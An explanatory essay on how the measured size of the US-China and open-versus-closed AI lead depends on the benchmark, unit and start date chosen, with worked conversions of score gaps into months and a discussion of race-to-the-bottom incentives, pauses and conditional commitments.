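# How the measured size of an AI lead depends on the metric, and what that means for racing, pauses and conditional commitments

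## What does it mean to be ahead in AI?

A lead in AI is how far one developer or country is ahead of another on some stated measure, in points on a test or in months. Governments and companies cite such leads when they argue about how fast to build AI and whether anyone can safely slow down. The United States' lead over China gets the most attention, and in 2026 reputable sources disagreed about whether it still existed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, found that the performance gap between the two countries' models "has effectively closed". On 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told a Harvard audience that the United States was about six months ahead.

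Jake Sullivan put the American lead over China at "somewhere in the order of six months", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead largely to American access to advanced chips. He said China produces only about four percent as many chips as Nvidia, the American chip designer, but that smuggling and remote access push its effective share closer to 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke at the same event, agreed that the United States was ahead on the most advanced models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

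What each source was comparing is a better starting point for explaining the disagreement than a widening of the gap between March, the date of Stanford's figures, and October. Four days after Sullivan spoke, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at its lowest on record. Explaining the comparisons requires a few terms.

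### Basic terms

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. On ClockBench, for instance, models read analogue clocks. The best model in Stanford HAI's survey got 50.1 percent right, and humans got 90.1 percent.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and it soon loses that position to better models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, so both were frontier models.

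Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The maker of a closed model keeps the parameters to itself and sells access, as Anthropic does with Claude.

The leader is the party ahead on the measure under discussion, and the follower is the one behind. A company can be both at once, as Google was in March 2026, when it was behind Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers.

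### Four choices behind any claim about a lead

Anyone who states the size of an AI lead has chosen whom to compare, what to measure, which unit to use and which date to count from, often without saying so.

Which country is ahead can depend on which models are compared. The best American model beat the best Chinese one on Arena in March 2026, but China has led among open-weight models since late 2024, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of openly available language models. Comparing open models with closed ones overlaps with comparing China with America, but the two comparisons give different gaps. In Stanford HAI's March figures, the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was closed, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored slightly lower. The top American model therefore had a larger lead over the best open model than over the best Chinese one.

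Frontier AI looks much less concentrated when companies are compared instead of countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, uses an index of concentration that rises as fewer producers account for more of the frontier models. The index stays near 500, which is low, when calculated by developer, but exceeds 5,000 when calculated by country. Many firms compete at the frontier, and most of them are in the United States or China, so a developer's nearest rival may well be in its own country.

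The size of a lead also depends on what is measured. Sullivan's "frontier" suggests comparing each side's best model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, instead compares three American "frontier champions" with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Even a count of models depends on which models qualify. *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Chinese organisations released 79 frontier models in 2025 and American organisations released 68. According to Business Today, Stanford HAI counted 50 major models from the United States and 30 from China for the same year.

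Other measures don't assess model quality. *The ATOM Report* finds that China's lead in the adoption of open models is larger than its lead in their performance, which makes sense if people who want an open model tend to pick the best one. Business Today also reports Stanford's finding that China leads in research publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. These findings are compatible with an American lead in the best model, so "ahead in AI" has no meaning without a specified measure.

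The unit matters too. Stanford HAI compares scores, so it reports the gap in points or percentages, while Sullivan spoke in months. Converting between them requires an assumption about how fast scores rise. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang measures the American lead in models in months, but he gives the lead in computing capacity, which is an input, as a multiple of roughly seven.

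A lead measured in months is also ambiguous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development that distinguishes two quantities. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. "Six months ahead" could mean either, and the two can differ considerably because a follower that has been learning from the leader has less left to learn as it gets closer.

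The last choice is which date to count from. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it to selected partners in March and puts it on sale in June, and a rival releases a matching model in September. The rival is eight months behind counting from internal completion, six from limited release and three from public release. If the rival had finished its model in July, the gap between the two completion dates would be six months.

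Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*, measures the lead from when an American company releases the best new model to when a Chinese company matches it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, likewise defines the frontier as the most capable model publicly or commercially available on a given day. As a check, it also uses a narrower frontier that excludes models costing more than ten times as much to use as the cheapest basic one. Outsiders can apply these definitions, but they miss whatever developers have not released, which can be important. Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous to release because of cybersecurity concerns, as Shivaram (2026) reported for NPR in May. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading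 companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

A model's standing also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). New models from four American companies had overtaken it.

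The two claims about the United States and China could both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. In March, Stanford HAI compared each country's best publicly ranked model and gave the gap in points, based on users' votes. In October, Sullivan gave the gap "at the frontier" in months, and the Crimson's account of his talk gives neither a test nor a starting date.

### The race-to-the-bottom argument

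Much of the interest in the size of a lead comes from the argument that competition can start a race to the bottom, in which each rival cuts its safety work because it fears that the others will. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out this argument as it applies to companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

1. Responsible development costs time and money. A company has to test its systems, study their likely effects on society, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project.
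2. Coming first pays better than coming second. The first company can make it costly for customers to switch, and can get hold of scarce hardware, data and researchers early.
3. A company that spends less on safety can therefore move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's.
4. The closer the rivals are, the more a company stands to gain by cutting safety work while the others keep theirs up. This is where the size of the lead enters.
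5. Rivals that see a cut, or expect one, make cuts of their own to hold their places.
6. Once all of them have cut, they stand in roughly the order they would have had anyway, with riskier systems.

A close race can give developers more reason to skip tests. Suppose a developer could save three months by skipping some. If it is two months behind, that could put it in front, but if it is a year behind, it would stay behind and have a less safe product. Askell and colleagues note that the leader, too, has less incentive to trade safety for speed when its lead over second place is larger. They add that a formal race model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) supports this.

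They also describe the problem as a game between two companies, each of which can keep up its safety work or cut it. Let *p* be the probability a company gives to the other's keeping it up. Let *a* be the value to the company when both keep it up, *b* when it alone does, *c* when it alone cuts, and *d* when both cut. Keeping up the safety work is then rational if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

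A close rival raises *c*, the reward for cutting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 3, *b* is 0 and *d* is 1. If cutting alone wins the race and is worth 4, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so safety work is never the better choice, however much the company trusts its rival. If the rival is so far behind that cutting alone gains little, and is worth only 2 after accounting for accidents and lost reputation, safety work is better whenever *p* is above one half. A close rival also lowers *p*, because each company knows how tempted the other is to cut and trusts it less.

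Askell and colleagues admit that the argument's most doubtful premise is the value of coming first. Latecomers can use the leader's research for free, and they know more about the market and the rules by the time they enter. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary similarly questions whether it matters which country first builds AI that surpasses human cognitive power if the other gets there perhaps six months later. If coming first is worth little, nobody has much reason to skip a test, even when the lead is very narrow. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. They also think the argument applies to a race with no end, because the companies in it still have reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them is small.

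Drug companies also gain from speed, but on the whole they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. If so, a narrow lead is most dangerous where safety work is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

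The same argument applies to governments. According to Bengio and colleagues, countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable measures. A government's belief about its rivals can therefore discourage it from adopting safety measures, even if the belief is wrong. In the talk where he gave his six-month estimate, Sullivan called avoiding a race to the bottom "perhaps the most important race of them all".

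### Three decisions that depend on the lead

Developers and governments have to decide how much time and computing power to devote to safety while they compete. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, the answer depends on how likely they are to lose their place as a result. For this decision, the relevant rival is whoever could take that place, at home or abroad.

They may also have to decide whether to pause. One of Shivaram's interviewees asked whether a lead of even a few months would give the United States a chance to deal with some cyber vulnerabilities before China could try them out. The answer depends on the time left before a follower reaches a particular capability, which a gap in test scores does not directly measure. In Gan's analysis, a country that pauses alone uses up its lead, but two countries that pause together can keep the distance between them, so long as each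 would have time to respond if the other secretly carried on.

Finally, a developer or government can promise to slow down or take a safety measure on condition that its rivals do the same or are in a certain position. Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected the two countries to negotiate eventually. Companies have made such promises on their own. Askell and colleagues recount that OpenAI committed in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Whether that promise applies depends on how "close" is defined.

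## How is a difference in scores turned into months?

Most estimates of a lead compare the scores of each side's best model and use release dates to convert the difference into months. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, this method put China between five weeks and eleven months behind the United States. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reached both figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by varying the kind of time gap, the scale for the scores and how progress between releases was filled in.

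### Three kinds of time gap

If the leader's best score today is *L* and the follower's is *F*, the gap is *G* = *L* − *F* points. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached *F*. The catch-up time is the time from today until the follower reaches *L*. The forward-looking gap is the time from the day the leader reached *L* to the day the follower does, so it equals the catch-up time plus the time since the leader reached *L*.

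Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 50 in January and one scoring 60 in April, and the follower releases one scoring 50 in July. The backward-looking gap in July is six months. If the follower reaches 60 the next February, the forward-looking gap is ten months, counted from April, and the catch-up time is seven months, counted from July.

Anyone can work out a backward-looking gap from a list of past releases. The other two need a forecast, which scaling01 points out depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up its own developers. Published gaps are therefore usually backward-looking.

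If both sides improve steadily, two formulas roughly convert the score gap, *G* = *L* − *F*, into months. Suppose the leader gains *a* points a month and the follower gains *b*. The leader's score *m* months ago was *L* − *a·m*. This equals the follower's current score, *F*, when *m* = *G*/*a*, which is the backward-looking gap. The follower's score *n* months from now will be *F* + *b·n*. This equals the leader's current score, *L*, when *n* = *G*/*b*, which is the catch-up time.

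A difference in scores can be turned into months using either the leader's pace or the follower's, and the two results match only if both improve at the same pace. A leader that is six points ahead and gains 1.5 points a month passed the follower's current score four months ago. If the follower gains one point a month, it will take six months to reach the leader's current score.

A follower that improves faster than the leader needs less time to reach the leader's present level than the backward-looking gap suggests. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models handle tasks that take people 1.74 times as long as the tasks open-weight models handle, a difference of 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they were at the open-weight models' present level 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months ago, which is the gap Mozilla reports. Open-weight models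 double theirs every 3.9 months, and at that pace they need only 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level.

When the follower reached the leader's current score, it would still be behind, because the leader would have improved too. If the leader's score rises by *a* per month and the follower's by *b*, a gap of *G* becomes *G* + (*a* − *b*)·*t* after *t* months. The gap closes only if the follower improves faster, and closing it then takes *G*/(*b* − *a*) months, which is nearly eleven months on Mozilla's figures.

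### How the indexes produce a score

Dividing a gap in points by the pace of progress makes sense only if a point means about the same thing everywhere on the scale. Percentages on a single test don't meet this condition, because a test barely separates models that get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is an attempt at a scale that does. It applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that puts the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which borrows a technique that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark,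 as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*·(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The same rise in capability, from 145 to 150, therefore raises a model's expected score by 10 percentage points on WeirdML (from 49 to 59) and by 24 on ARC-AGI (from 48 to 72).

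Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores it has. A benchmark is rated as hard if strong models fail it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

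Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model an estimate with a 90 percent interval. The conversion from points to months relies on the scale being linear. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

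The Artificial Analysis index is much simpler. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on nine tests, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups into four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, and the company chooses the weight of each test within it.

The choice of tests can change the measured gap overnight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. (Moonshot had announced the model but not yet published its weights.) On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions weighted at 10 percent, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 37, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. A new test of scientific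 research tasks, weighted at 15 percent, accounts for another 3.75. But K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, so giving that test more weight would have narrowed the gap.

Nobody can read a trend across a break like that, so on the same day Artificial Analysis launched a second scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models over time.

scaling01 objects to the Artificial Analysis index on two grounds. People pick the weights, and the average takes no account of how hard each test is or how much it reveals. In July 2026, tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the total. The blogger still thinks the index ranks models well for everyday usefulness, and it agrees with users' experience.

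The ECI involves choices too, because Epoch AI decides which benchmarks to collect. It leaves out those that produce Elo-type ratings instead of scores between 0 and 1, such as WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by models. Kimi K3 beat every other model there. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. The ECI is the better guide to general ability, and its linear scale makes it better suited to the formulas above, but someone who mainly wants to know how well a model does office work or writes code could reasonably prefer the other index.

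### Kimi K3, step by step

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and below its Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 seven weeks (49 days) before Moonshot announced K3, and Fable 5 37 days before. The American frontier therefore passed K3's level between those two releases, which makes the backward-looking gap 1.2 to 1.6 months.

The range comes from the irregular timing of releases. Developers improve their models more or less continuously, but outsiders see a new score only every few weeks or months, and it almost never equals the follower's score. Counting from the leader's nearest weaker model overstates the gap, because the leader had not yet reached K3's level when that model came out, while counting from its nearest stronger model understates the gap, because the leader had already passed that level. scaling01 reports both figures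 and draws a straight line between the two models' scores to estimate when the leader matched K3, which gives a gap of 1.5 months.

Another method is to fit a smooth curve through each country's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. On the Artificial Analysis index this gives a gap of 2.9 months, about twice the gap found by comparing K3 with its neighbours. K3 scored noticeably higher than earlier Chinese models. Comparing it with its neighbours counts that whole jump, but the jump only slightly raises a curve fitted to all the Chinese models.

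The better method depends on whether K3's jump lasts. The blogger prefers fitted curves because they reflect the longer trend and can show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they depend on the type of curve and hide real breaks in a trend. The estimate of 2.9 months is too long if K3 was such a break, and the estimate of 1.5 months is too short if K3 was a lucky release.

Repeating the exercise on the ECI took more guesswork, because Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3. scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indexes for earlier models, and got 158.3. When Epoch AI's first test results arrived, K3 had done poorly on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 then fitted the ECI directly to the available results and got 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from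 153.9 to 158.2. All the ECI gaps for K3 are calculated from this figure, which is the blogger's own preliminary estimate.

K3's score of 155.5 put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The backward-looking gap is therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months, while fitted trends give 6.1 months. The 4.4-to-5.3-month range reflects only the time between those two releases, and the uncertainty in K3's score matters more. On Epoch AI's May 2026 scores for American models, K3 at the bottom of its uncertainty interval would fall just short of GPT-5.2 Pro and be about seven months behind. At the top, it would match GPT-5.5 and be less than three months behind.

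None of these figures depends on the best American model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but not released. Mythos scored well above K3, but a backward-looking gap depends only on when the leader passed the follower's level. To take account of Mythos, scaling01 had to estimate a forward-looking gap.

The score for Mythos also had to be estimated, because Anthropic had rated it only on its own version of the ECI. The blogger converted that rating to 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166, which put Mythos about 5.5 points ahead of K3. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year, or 1.15 a month, so *G*/*b* gives a catch-up time of 4.8 months. The published projection is slightly longer because it follows Moonshot's fitted trend, and K3 was a little above that trend. The trend reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, which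 is 5.3 months after K3's announcement and 8.6 months after that of Mythos. The trend for Chinese frontier models as a whole reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, which gives a forward-looking gap of eleven months from the announcement of Mythos.

| Estimate for July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking gap, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Backward-looking gap, fitted trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
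| Forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | not estimated | 8.6 months |
| Forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview, China's trend | not estimated | 11 months |
| Catch-up time to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | not estimated | 5.3 months |
| Catch-up time to Mythos Preview, China's trend | not estimated | 7.7 months |

Press coverage at the time was closer to the estimates in the top left of the table. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who spoke of a lead of "weeks". That fits a comparison with neighbouring models on the Artificial Analysis index, but hardly any of the other estimates.

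### Epoch AI's averages

Measuring the gap on the day of a big release by the follower understates how far behind the follower usually is. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the gap over every day in a period. It found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

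For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no more than one point higher. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 145.3 when it came out in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, more than a point higher, so the gap was then about five months. It grew by a day for every day without a better Chinese model.

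This kind of gap is sensitive to small changes in the scores, and Epoch AI's scores change because it refits the whole index as new results come in. By May 2026, it had raised the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.6 to 146.5, and that of o3 only from 146.8 to 147.3. The two models were now within a point of each other and would count as equal. The gap on 1 December 2025, the day DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, could then be measured from the release of GPT-5 in August instead of o3 in April. That would shorten it from seven and a half months to about four, even though neither model had changed.

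Epoch AI's other series compares open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months and about seven points since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and eight points.

The newer figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and refits the index to each one. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average would have been six months. This choice makes a bigger difference than the change since October.

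The formulas allow a rough check. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the frontier had risen by about 1.6 points a month. At that pace, eight points correspond to five months, halfway between the lenient and strict figures.

The catch-up time was probably longer. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the best open-weight score rose by 1.1 points a month. At that pace, gaining eight points would take about seven months. Five months is a short period for estimating a pace, though, and one strong release would change the result.

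The two series overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average gap between the countries was still more than twice the October average for open-weight models, partly because American companies also release open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was only about ten weeks behind the closed frontier by one measure, which shortened the gap between open and closed models but not the gap between China and the US.

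The latest overall average in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, is from May. Its later figures cover single fields, such as cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026. The overall difference in points may have shrunk over the summer, since Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points between the best closed and open-weight models on 1 September. Epoch AI cautions that its averages may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

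### Raschka's December estimate

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Raschka, gives the most recent overall estimate, using the new Progress Index. For each open-weight model, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. This counts from the nearest stronger model, so it gives the lower of the two possible figures.

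On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind by the same measure. The difference of 84 days put China about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 of the 93 days are the time that had passed since. Claude Fable 5.2 had set the frontier at 368 points by the day of the estimate, but the lag would still have been 93 days if the frontier had been at 340 or 400. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same point in a June analysis of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already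 nine points above it on the Artificial Analysis index.

Raschka's method puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights were released. On the older index, 37 days separated it from Claude Fable 5 in July. The difference comes from the scale and perhaps partly from the starting date, since Moonshot's announcement and the release of the weights may not have fallen on the same day.

### Two forecasts

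Around June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the backward-looking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on about 3 December 2026. That prediction failed by Raschka's estimate, which put the best open-weight model three months behind on that date. Raschka used a different index from the same company, but the original index doesn't support the prediction either, since K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on it in late October.

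Dborin did not take the date very seriously and had already found its weakness. Repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks gave an average gap of just under five months that barely changed over the whole period. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the gap fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the gap grew moderately. The date depended on the decline continuing in a straight line, but coding accounted for most of that decline and its gap could shrink little further.

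scaling01 found a similar split between the two indexes in July. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend for Chinese models overtakes the American one in late 2027, and Moonshot passes Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the trends never cross. The failure of the zero-gap forecast is some reason to distrust the first pair of dates.

In early December 2026, the two projected dates for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, 23 December and 7 March 2027, were still ahead. There are signs that the earlier date may prove about right, or even a little late. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is above Claude Fable 5 and no higher than Claude Fable 5.1. On the ECI, Fable 5 scores 160, according to scaling01, and Fable 5.1 scores 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The ECI estimate for Mythos, 161, also falls between those two models' scores.

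If K3.1 Pro's position were the same on the ECI, a Chinese model might have matched Mythos by 4 November, when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, seven months after Anthropic's announcement. But K3 had looked much stronger on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro. Only an ECI score for K3.1 Pro would settle the question, and even that would be compared with an estimate, since the 161 for Mythos is itself a conversion.

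By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which is 13 points above the estimate for Mythos. At the pace scaling01 calculated for Moonshot, gaining 13 points would take another eleven months.

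## Do equal benchmark scores mean the lead is gone?

Benchmark parity means two models score about equally on a test or set of tests, though they may still differ a great deal on other work. The best-known case of near-parity is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which used ratings based on users' votes on Arena. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web (2026) both gave the gap as 2.7 percent.

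### What a gap of 39 points means

Arena's ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. A model rates higher the more often voters prefer its answers, especially over those of highly rated rivals. If two ratings differ by *d* points, the higher-rated model should win this share of the votes between the two, leaving out ties:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For 39 points the result is 0.556, so people should prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time.

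The figure of 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it depends on the arbitrary point where Arena's rating scale starts. The formula for predicting preferences uses only the difference between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The gap would then be 39 out of 2,464, or 1.6 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4 percent. In both cases, people would still prefer Claude's answer 56 percent of the time.

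The Next Web compares the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023, but these are in different units. Using Arena scores for both dates is a fairer comparison. According to Fortune, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A gap of 300 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring model 85 percent of the time. The leading model's preference rate has since fallen from at least 85 percent to 56 percent, which is a large drop.

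By March 2026 the gap between the countries was also not much wider than the gaps between American rivals. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points, 22 fewer than Anthropic's, so people should prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 percent of the time.

A 56 percent share of the votes can result from very different leads, though. Claude's answers might be slightly better on every kind of question, or the two models might be equally good on seven questions out of eight, with Claude winning every vote on the eighth, which also gives 56 percent. If the eighth question is the hard one, somebody who asks only hard questions will see a large lead.

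Votes also reflect what people like, which can differ from what works. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 came second on Arena's web development leaderboard, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It did much worse on PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. The leaderboard and PortBench involve different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast.

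### Tests that every strong model passes

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and it is then a poor way to tell which of them is better. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturated within months.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include three sets of competition mathematics problems for advanced high school students. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three leading American models all scored between 95 and 100 percent on every set. On one set, both Chinese models scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview, which beat them easily in hacking and software engineering. Another set has only 30 problems, so the difference between the highest and lowest scores, 100 and 97.1 percent, is less than one problem. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is a bigger difference than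 the one between models.

When a benchmark is close to saturated, a large difference in ability can produce almost no difference in scores. Suppose one model's odds of solving any task are ten times another's. On tasks the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one succeeds 91 percent of the time, a gap of 41 percentage points. On tasks the weaker model solves 97 percent of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.7 percent of the time, a gap of less than three points.

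Statistical indexes such as the ECI account for saturated tests by estimating how hard each test is. A plain average makes no such adjustment, so every saturated test in it pulls the models' scores closer together.

### Public tests and private tests

A model's score on a public test can also rise by more than its ability does. The questions may get into the training data by accident, or the developer may train on similar tasks until the score goes up. Both are less likely if the questions are private.

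An analysis of 17 benchmarks from around May 2026 found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The analysts divided each test into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, so each of those levels counted as a 4.3-month gap. The analysts left out a level if a major model that had not taken the test would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the analysts overruled it in a few cases where they thought it was too strict. That left about 110 measurements.

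The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had since grown on both public and private tests. But Dborin found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024.

Optimisation for public tests is one plausible reason for the difference of about four months. Another is that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions but sometimes run open-weight models badly. Some of the "private" tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and the makers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions when their models took the test. Both would make the closed models look further ahead. The gap was widest on reasoning tests, and all three of those were private, so the type of question may matter as well as its secrecy.

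Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do. They have a reason to, since they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But Lambert thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that focus alone, and calls the models "genuinely strong".

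### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with test results about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On 1 May, CAISI published its own evaluation, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and close to GPT-5.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty with the ECI's formula, but left out the slopes and applied the formula to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The five fields count equally, as do the benchmarks within each field. To find the lag, CAISI fitted trend lines to the capabilities of each country's frontier models over time, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

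CAISI reports capability in Elo-type points, where a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent. These points can't be compared with Arena's, which measure the odds of winning a vote.

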